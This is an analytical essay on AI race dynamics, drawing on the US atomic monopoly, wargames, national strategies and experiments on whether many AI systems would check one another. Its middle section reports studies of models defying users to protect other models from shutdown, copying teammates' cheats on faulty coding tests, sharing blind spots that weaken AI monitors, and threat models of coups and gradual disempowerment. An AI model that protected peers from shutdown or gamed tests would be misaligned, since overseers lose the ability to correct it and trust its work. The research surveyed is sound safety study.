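The monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates it from the first American test, on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs. The book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States* gives these figures:

| Year | American atomic bombs | Total explosive yield, in megatons |
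|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

Military planners thought the United States needed far more atomic bombs than it had. Little more than a month after Hiroshima, the US Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002) gives an estimate of 400 to defeat the Soviet Union. When President Truman learned the true size of the stockpile in 1947, someone in the room thought he "looked grim and gray". The country still had fewer than 200 bombs in 1949.

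The United States would also have struggled to deliver its atomic bombs. Until mid-1948, only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and they could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare two a day, so preparing the 50 bombs of 1948 would have taken 25 days. General Curtis LeMay ordered a simulated attack late that year, and no crew hit its target. Half the simulated bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away, too far for a bomb of the Hiroshima type to be effective.

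Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had about 175 army divisions. American planners expected them to overrun continental Europe within six months of the start of a war, and some expected it to take only two. Under the American plan, Allied troops would retreat, bombers would slowly wear down Soviet industry with atomic bombs, and the United States would then raise a new army to retake Europe. The planners did not expect the bombing alone to win the war. Some of their estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but *The Soviet Union versus the United States* concludes that Western armies were too weak to defend Europe in any case.

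The United States had a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world without having a decisive strategic advantage. By the time it had enough atomic bombs to do severe damage, the monopoly was over.

### Why the United States did not try to dominate

Some people wanted to use the American atomic monopoly while it lasted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any untrusted country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed a plan that would have produced something close to a singleton. He argued that the West should press the Soviet Union, under threat of war if necessary, to accept an international authority with control over all atomic weapons.

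According to the military historian Gentile, the idea of preventive war spread widely among American military thinkers after 1945. But attacking first went against a strong American ideal, so leaders who favoured preventive war were often cryptic about it.

In September 1948 Truman approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons if war came, and he told his defence secretary that he prayed he would never have to make that decision but would make it if necessary. He was willing to use the bomb in a war someone else had started, but not to start one to keep the monopoly. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) similarly wrote in 1994 that the West had not been inclined to exploit its window of opportunity.

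It is hard to know how much this restraint mattered, because the United States also lacked the means to win quickly. By 1953 it had more than 1,000 bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps 120, and the United States still did not attack. This is only partial evidence that restraint mattered, because by then the Soviet Union could have retaliated.

The monopoly did have some influence on Soviet behaviour. Stalin gave up his demand for an occupation zone in Japan and withdrew his troops from Iran when the Iranians took the matter to the United Nations. In June 1948 he challenged the United States directly by cutting off land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. But Soviet forces left the American and British airlift largely alone, although they could have crippled it merely by jamming radar, and Stalin eventually lifted the blockade without getting what he wanted. *The Soviet Union versus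 the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed the possibility of an atomic attack in their decisions about Berlin.

Soviet leaders took the danger of an American nuclear attack more seriously than American plans warranted. After the first Soviet test, Stalin said that if the Soviet bomb had come a year or 18 months later, the Americans might have "tested" theirs on the Soviet Union. The side that is ahead can frighten a rival into a crash programme even if it doesn't intend to use its advantage.

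An AI lead could turn into usable power much faster than the American nuclear lead did. The United States took four years to go from two atomic bombs to 170, while a developer can copy a finished model to all of its data centres almost at once. The developer would still need chips to run the copies, and time to build weapons or factories if the AI could not achieve its aims without them. We also can't infer from Truman's restraint what an AI pursuing its own goals would do, the case that worries Eliezer Yudkowsky most.

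### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet spies took a great deal of information from the Manhattan Project. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the physicist Klaus Fuchs alone had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to the newspaper report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. FAS cites estimates that the spies together sped it up by about two years. If these figures are right, the US monopoly would have lasted five or six years without espionage, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

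Soviet scientists still had to do the work themselves, despite the stolen information. Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising research by the historian David Holloway, explains that Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic bomb project, could not tell his colleagues about the spying. Instead, he suggested promising lines of research in meetings, which they then investigated themselves. Stealing model weights would spare a follower far more of the work than this spying did.

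Groves had also tried to keep uranium out of Soviet hands. He secretly controlled 97 per cent of the world's known supply, and the shortage slowed the Soviet project considerably. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it, and Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb ahead of everything else. American controls on chip exports resemble Groves's policy, except that a follower has to build factories to get advanced chips rather than prospect for them.

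American experts greatly overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet test, but the test came in August 1949. People with the most access to secrets tended to give the longest estimates. Gordin adds that forecasters rarely specified whether they meant a first test, a stockpile or a bomb that could reach America, and sees the same problem in forecasts of AGI. The American forecasters had to track only one rival's progress on a technology their own country had already built, whereas a leading AI developer has to estimate its lead over several rivals, each with unreleased models.

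### Ding's case for spreading a technology

An atomic bomb has few uses outside war, but AI could change almost every industry. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gain most from such general-purpose technologies by using them widely, even if another country invented them.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* contrasts this with the older "leading sectors" theory, in which a great power rises by nearly monopolising innovation in a few important new industries. In Ding's account, a general-purpose technology takes a long time to raise productivity because companies in many industries have to adapt their work to it. The country with enough ordinary engineers to do the adapting pulls ahead, since a handful of brilliant laboratories can't do it for those companies.

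Japan is one of Ding's cases. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s feared Japan would become the world's leading economic power because it dominated consumer electronics and semiconductors. If dominating leading sectors were enough, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it never did. Ding attributes this to computers spreading more widely through the American economy, helped by an education system that trained many more people in software.

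Productivity figures are consistent with this. The economists Fumio Hayashi and Edward Prescott estimated that Japan's total factor productivity, its output for a given amount of labour and capital, grew by 2.4 per cent a year from 1983 to 1991 but only 0.2 per cent a year from 1991 to 2000. By then, Americans were using computers throughout their economy. But Japan's property and share prices had also collapsed around 1990, leaving its banks with many bad loans, so slow adoption of computers can explain only part of the difference.

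Ding's book examines how technology, if it drove Britain's rise, helped the country lead in productivity. In an interview with ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, he said the book was not a complete explanation of why Britain became a great power. A country could follow Ding's advice, become the richest in the world and still be unable to dominate other countries.

The main objection is that AI, unlike electricity, could do research and improve itself while other countries were still retraining their engineers. The inventor's head start might then grow faster than anyone could spread the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt, which would fit Ding's theory. It also argues that at most one party could win a race to superintelligence, whereas dozens of countries got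 rich with electricity.

The objection is strongest if the returns to AI research are high and the leader keeps its best AI to itself. Otherwise Ding's theory should hold up fairly well. Even then, AI could do much of the adapting that used to require engineers, which would weaken the advantage of a country with a large trained workforce.

Ding's theory does not rule out a single winner either. If widespread use improves the leader's models, as Tobias Sytsma suggests, the country that spreads AI most successfully might be impossible to catch.

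These cases are weak evidence by themselves. There has been only one atomic monopoly, and Ding draws on just three industrial revolutions. People who cite a case already know how it ended, so they can easily find one that fits their view. Daniel Kokotajlo chose steamships and the German army of 1939 to show how much a lead of a few decades can matter, but someone who doubts that leads matter could choose the atomic monopoly.

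### Intelligence Rising

Wargames let people explore situations with no precedent. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game, teams play the United States, China and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators ran 43 games over four years, totaling almost 200 hours of play.

The facilitators found that racing tended to make the simulated world less stable. Players often negotiated international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could suddenly change the direction of AI development. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

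The facilitators drew these lessons from their experience of running the games. They therefore describe common patterns rather than how often one player came to dominate, several players shared power, or the game ended in catastrophe.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. That may well be realistic, but it was the moderator's judgement. If a game's designers believe that chip bans provoke wars or that leads grow over time, the game will keep producing those outcomes.

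The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also runs tabletop exercises. A participant in one described a phase in which a single unreleased AI with nearly half the world's computing power was far ahead of all others. In another phase, the public had access to frontier AI, but this made little difference to the outcome. The same participant thought the Chinese team could have played more boldly and might have done better by seeking a deal early. One team's caution can decide a game like this, so a single result is weak evidence of which outcome is likely.

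### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND, an American research organisation, has run many more games, but nobody in them tries to win. Players in a "Day After" exercise act as senior American officials who must respond to a crisis caused by AI. The player acting as National Security Advisor leads the discussion, and the group recommends a course of action to the president. Girven reported in 2025 that RAND had run 52 two-hour games using nine scenarios. These totalled more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at about 13 people a game. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports that the number of games is in the hundreds.

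*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario closest to a race for AGI, which had been run six times. Players first learn that China will spend $200 billion trying to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

Players' recommendations depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did were more willing to take aggressive steps, including ones that would bypass normal government procedures or destabilize relations with China. Players who worried more about AI safety were willing to trade some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Many wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether a first-mover advantage was real.

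This is roughly how the teams behave in *Racing to the precipice*, where competitors take more risks when they think second place is much worse than first. It suggests that believing in a single winner could make the race more dangerous even if the belief is false. The evidence is limited, since it comes from six groups giving advice in an exercise with no real consequences.

RAND has since reported on other scenarios:

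- Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, cover four runs.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report ten exercises with 119 participants, in which the accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a pandemic.
- Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, draws on 26 games about severe economic disruption.

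The exercises end with advice, before anyone finds out whether it works, so they can't show how often one country or company would come to dominate. The scenarios also fix some of the most important decisions in advance. Two Moonshots, for instance, starts with China already racing to meet a 12-month deadline it has set itself, so players never see whether China would have raced if the United States had acted differently earlier.

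A more informative experiment would vary the rules. Some groups could play a version in which followers catch up within three months, while others play one in which the lead grows. If players raced just as hard in both, their beliefs and habits would be driving the race more than the technology was. The experiment would take many games, and experienced officials have little time to play them.

AI agents could play some of the roles in wargames. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise set in the summer of 2027 in which members of Congress played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Such an agent may imitate China's past behaviour well, but those records don't cover what Beijing would do if an American company announced AGI.

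Games played entirely by language models would be cheap enough to repeat thousands of times, so researchers could count how often each outcome occurs. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* against relying on the results. When a language model both plays and referees, it determines what each side attempts and what happens next, so the referee can cause an escalation that no player chose. It may also be hard to tell why the model ruled as it did. Matlin thinks no such game should inform policy unless its makers can present evidence, which outsiders can audit, that it is safe for that purpose.

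## Experiments on whether many AI systems would check one another

Balaji Srinivasan expected many AIs of similar strength to balance one another, and David Sacks hoped that having several strong companies would make it harder to abuse power. Having many AI systems can protect people from those that misbehave only if the systems fail at different times and in different ways, have different aims, and notice and resist one another's misconduct. Researchers have tested versions of all three conditions, but on tasks far smaller in scale than a struggle for power.

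### Whether different models make different mistakes

Suppose five AI monitors each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are independent, all five miss one attack in 100,000. If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they all miss about one attack in 20, which is 5,000 times as often.

Today's models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

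Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, comparing each only with other developers' models of similar ability. Their measure builds on a simpler one:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two unrelated models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will, by chance, both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If they match in this way on 91 per cent, halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and allow for each model's confidence.

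The researchers then had nine models mark other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen's answers as correct, but only 67 per cent of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama had done better on a multiple-choice version of the test. The Llama scored 51 per cent on that version and the smaller Qwen 41 per cent. A company that buys its monitor from a competitor may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

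The overlap also appears in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If N forecasters make errors of similar size and every pair has correlation r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. The three models are then worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between small models making rough numerical estimates, so 30 such estimates are worth only 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than the rest.

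*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining different models reduced shared failures, but improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the models had failed independently.

How much plurality helps depends on what people do when the models disagree. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. Plurality therefore offers much better protection if a single objection can halt a dangerous action than if the majority decides, provided that someone can tell which objections are sound. The Gradient Institute warns that a fault shared by every agent looks to a human operator like successful confirmation, so people may not realise that anything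 is wrong when no model objects.

All this evidence concerns facts, forecasts and estimates, and much of it comes from older models. Two models that misread the same statute may still have different goals. Shared errors make one AI less likely to spot another's misconduct, but they don't show whether it would take part.

### Whether their aims differ

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six developers and found that all of them sometimes defied their users to protect another model, although nobody had asked them to. An AI that protects others from being shut down is poorly suited to checking them, whatever its reason. Fortune (2026) quoted the researchers' suggestion that the cause might be a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The models may also be imitating human loyalty in their training data.

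Aims can also converge through conformity. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of agents choosing between two opinions. At each step, one agent saw everyone else's choice and then made its own. Let m be the majority's margin, from −1 when all agents hold the second opinion to 1 when all hold the first. The chance that an agent chose the first opinion was close to

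½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias towards the first opinion.

If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time. If 90 per cent of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only 8 per cent of the time. A group that starts with such a majority can keep it for a long time, even though every member leans towards the first opinion. Groups of Gemini agents could get stuck like this on about 60 per cent of the opinion pairs, and groups of ChatGPT agents on about 30 per cent.

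In one case, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents, whose opinions never changed, to a group of 50 and later removed them. The group kept its new opinion. But on renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect because the model's own bias was too strong.

All the agents in each group ran the same model, so these experiments do not show how rival models would behave together. "Misaligned" here means only that a group settled on the opposite of its usual preference, which may be harmless.

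### Whether agents resist a teammate's cheating

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested resistance to misconduct more directly, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means earning a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test and told them to report any task they could not complete. In most experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier submissions.

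The results in this table come from several of the experiments, all with the same OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, with a warning from an honest teammate | 82% |
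| An unlabelled cheat, with the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer ran the same model as the workers and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so detection was not the main problem. Even so, 59 of the 172 workers who saw those cheats went on to cheat. Agents may have taken acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label mattered so much. They may also have copied the cheats because cheating passed the faulty test and honest code always failed it.

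Vaid then placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. In the first round after the cheat, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. When honest agents posted warnings, only 12 per cent were cheating by then. On the next problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating persisted more in a separate experiment where each agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not.

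One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, resisted completely. It saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. If some developers' models reliably behave like this, a mixed population would be much safer than one made up of copies of GPT-5.6 Luna.

But knowing who developed a model is a poor guide to how it will behave. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models until they cheated on coding tests, then showed those models' code to other models as examples. After ten examples from one of Alibaba's models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 per cent of its submissions and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in about 77 per cent. The newer Claude Opus 5 cheated in 17 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1 per cent. Cheating can therefore pass from one developer's model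 to another's, and from a weak model to a much stronger one. How often it spreads also depends on the form of the cheat, since Claude Opus 4.7 copied a cruder trick from a Google model in only 19 per cent of its submissions.

Agents can copy this kind of cheating from one another, and it spreads more easily when honest solutions are scarce. Suppose each agent sees five successful programs from the previous round, and an agent that sees one cheat among them copies it 10 per cent of the time. If honest agents solve 80 per cent of the problems, each round multiplies a small share of cheats by about 5 × 0.1 / 0.8, or 0.63, so cheating dies out. If they solve only 40 per cent, the multiplier is 1.25 and cheating grows. Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats, but on hard problems cheating sometimes continued after the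 original cheater had gone. Code review by a separate model reduced the number of cheats that got through, but also rejected some honest solutions.

### From teammates to rivals

The agents in these experiments worked together and read one another's code. Competing companies' AIs would usually have separate memories and instructions, and a company could profit by exposing a rival's misconduct, whereas the agents in Vaid's experiments gained nothing by catching a cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks, and about 80 per cent of the agents ran on the same model. The 94 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often one company's AI would follow another's into serious wrongdoing.

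The results apply more directly where rivals' agents share something, such as an open-source code library or an online marketplace, because one developer's agent can learn from what another's got away with. Competition doesn't guarantee that these agents will expose each other, since rivals can profit from tolerating each other's misconduct as well as from reporting it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating.

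### Failures with no single culprit

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think AGI might first arise from many limited agents with complementary skills. One agent could find company reports, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, producing work that none could do alone. If enough agents combined enough skills, the network would amount to a "patchwork AGI", even if no single agent were an AGI. There might be no clear moment when it arrived, and people might struggle to say who was responsible for what it did.

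Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes futures in which AI technology leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. In one story, fully automated companies supply one another until they no longer need anything from people. Competitive pressure drives the process, so replacing any one company would hardly change the outcome. One objection is that a company whose AI truly served its shareholders would not use its resources to harm them. The story therefore depends on either a failure to align the AIs or competition strong enough to penalise companies that put people first.

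*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose control without any AI seeking power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need human work. About 60 per cent of national income in the United States goes to labour, which gives people money to spend and gives companies a reason to please them. If AI did the work more cheaply, companies that kept people in charge would lose to those that did not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to listen to voters. More competition between AI developers would not relieve this pressure and might increase it.

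*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. People who were losing their jobs might vote to restrict AI, and companies might run short of customers. Kulveit and colleagues expect these constraints to weaken, because companies that grow rich from AI can use their money to shape politics and public opinion. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether people would act while they still had enough economic and political power to succeed.

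### The case for a world of many AIs

People who favour a world of many AIs compare these dangers with those of a single ruler. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that one organisation in control of AGI could fix its own values permanently, attract ruthless people to its top jobs and bring everyone down with it if it failed. Rivals might even attack first if they feared that one project was about to take over. The essay acknowledges that a world of many AIs has serious dangers too, including wider access to dangerous biotechnology and repeated attempts at takeover, but argues that AI could make cooperation easier. For example, personal AIs could negotiate agreements for their owners, and programs could read one another's code to check that each would keep its side of a bargain.

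Having many AI systems also gives people a chance to correct mistakes. If the first AGI turns out badly but can't dominate the rest, people can learn from it and build the next one better, whereas under a flawed singleton they might never get another chance. This works only if defenders can contain a badly behaved AI, which might do irreparable damage first if attack is much easier than defence.

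Tomašev and colleagues suggest that many agents could be easier to govern than one AGI, because regulators can see transactions between agents more easily than they can interpret the inside of a single model. They propose linking each agent to a legal owner, requiring deposits that agents forfeit for misconduct, and pausing activity automatically when it becomes unstable. But they warn that safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones, as happens between firms that race. Their layers of protection are reliable only if they mostly fail independently, which is less likely if similar models do the monitoring.

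### Domination by one system and harm from all of them

Having many AI systems probably makes it harder for one to dominate. The others could resist it as long as they were strong enough and had some reason not to submit, even if they weren't honest and didn't care about people. None of these experiments tests that kind of resistance, and it would fail if one system became far stronger than the rest or found a weakness that all its rivals shared.

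Protecting people from all the systems together is harder, because some of the AIs must side with people even when the others do not. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in a narrow test, while other models copied the misconduct or protected one another. Even well-behaved AIs could gradually replace people in the work that gives people influence. The evidence therefore supports plurality as a partial safeguard against a single ruler, but gives little reason to expect it to protect people from AI systems as a group.

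## National strategies for winning and the lead each one needs

A government that doubts that AI systems will keep one another in check may want its own country's AI to be the strongest. It could race ahead, merge its AI companies into one project, or compete for users around the world. It could also threaten to stop any rival that tries to dominate, or decline to race. These strategies differ in how large a lead they need, how long the lead must last, and what would turn it into the promised result.

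### Racing to superintelligence

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that countries with superintelligence would completely dominate countries without it, so the United States and its allies had to develop it before China did. He compared the advantage to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with military technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours.

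Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal pace, a country would need a lead of two to three years to open a military gap like the one in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would equal ten years of ordinary progress, and a three-month lead would equal two and a half. But he thought a few months might be enough if the intelligence explosion was very fast, because the leader might then have superhuman AI hackers while its rival's AI was still at roughly human level.

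Aschenbrenner wanted the leader to use part of its lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. A two-year lead would allow this, but with a two-month lead he expected both sides to race with no margin for safety. Chinese models were roughly four to ten months behind American ones on most broad tests in 2026, so a six-month pause would have used up most or all of that lead.

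Under Aschenbrenner's plan, America would offer China a deal once America was clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and America would share the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that this assumes China would not go to war while America was pulling ahead. Aschenbrenner hoped the deal would prevent a last-ditch attack, but America would offer it just when China had the strongest reason to launch one.

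A country must also protect its lead from theft. Aschenbrenner warned that unless American companies tightened their security within 12 to 24 months, China could steal their key algorithms or even a finished model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the highest level keeps out the best-resourced states. Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

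### The AI Action Plan and the contest for users

*America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and President Trump's preamble, as quoted by Harvard Kennedy School, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the government's web page *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* gives an economic reason for wanting to win: whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and security benefits.

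A country can build the largest ecosystem without being far ahead in capability. Its models must be good enough and cheap enough when customers are choosing, and stay competitive until switching becomes expensive. Jeffrey Ding's theory that countries gain most from spreading a general-purpose technology supports this approach.

The *2025 AI Action Plan* summary in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists support for open-source AI among the plan's measures. Open models can win users quickly, but they also give competitors the leader's work, so a country can't use the same model both to spread its technology and to keep a secret lead. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese, not American.

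Wide use of AI may also take a long time to make a country richer. According to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that productivity gains have so far gone mainly to data-centre operators and software developers, especially in America. If so, a country with slightly worse models could still gain more than its rivals by using them better in factories, hospitals and offices.

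Later American policies emphasized national security more. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, and in June 2026 he signed an order on AI innovation and security. On 29 September 2026 he ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced. Regulators had 60 days to define the new term. The order applies the name to AI that already exists, so it does not show that the government is trying to build superintelligence in the usual sense.

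*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

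*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the idea that a country should give up safety rules to stay ahead. That trade makes sense only if leads last, regulation greatly slows innovation, and moving faster makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions. As evidence that leads don't last, the paper cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months.

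A short lead can also be an argument against regulation. If America is six months ahead, a rule that delays its models by a month shortens that lead by a sixth. How much this matters depends on what America could have done with the extra month. The loss is probably small for a country competing for users, but it could be large for one that expects a very fast intelligence explosion.

### One Western project or several

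In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. One way to do this would be to merge the leading American companies' work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) carefully analyzes that option.

Merging Western companies into one project would reduce racing between them, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and regulation could limit racing without a merger. Competition also helps safety in some ways, because companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

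The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A project with all the Western chips could move faster and gain a longer lead, which would give it more time to pause later. But it would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. China might respond by merging its own developers or blockading Taiwan. Pausing might also be politically difficult for a project founded to beat China, however far ahead it was.

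By a rough calculation, a few months of disruption would cancel the first year's benefit from a merger. Under Tadepalli's formula for software progress, a developer that doubles its computing power but keeps the same researchers speeds up by about 37 per cent, which adds a little more than four months of progress in a year. If the merger stopped research for just over three months, the faster work during the rest of the year would only make up for the lost time.

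Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from because it would have fewer systems to defend, more money to defend them, and better access to government protection. But thieves would also have more reason to attack it and might start earlier. Merging projects would therefore probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. The government could instead protect several companies or require them to protect themselves.

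Forethought's main worry about a single project is that it would concentrate power. Separate companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell their best models. A single project would lack both checks and would work more closely with the government. Its leaders could keep the strongest AI for themselves, or train it to be secretly loyal to them, which would make a coup easier. Lawmakers could design the project with checks and balances, or let many companies adapt and sell its models. But these protections would depend on policy, which a powerful project could abandon more easily than competing companies could ignore the need to sell good products.

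Forethought is very unsure whether merging would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would probably be bad. It says this guess could be wrong if separate companies are impossible to secure, if regulation fails to restrain them, or if China lacks the chips to speed up in response. The answer also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control, which Forethought puts below 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the risk is much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for less racing.

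Forethought doesn't think a merger is inevitable either. Rising costs should reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can share the market and both make money. The government can work closely with several companies, as it does with defence contractors. To stop a leader from gaining a decisive advantage, the government could make it sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If algorithms and chips each contribute a threefold increase a year, the rule would limit the lead to about a year.

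By late 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic were close to each other at the frontier, so a merger would have been simpler than in 2024. It would also have removed the competitor most able to check the leader.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to stop any country that tries to win alone. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A country that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would fear for its survival and sabotage the project. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney lists the likely methods as cyberattacks on data centres and even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. If every country expects such sabotage, none should try for dominance.

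Deterrence requires enough time for a country to notice a rival's AI project, decide what to do and sabotage it before it succeeds, but it doesn't require a lead. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected that fully automated research might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most projections put this at months or years.

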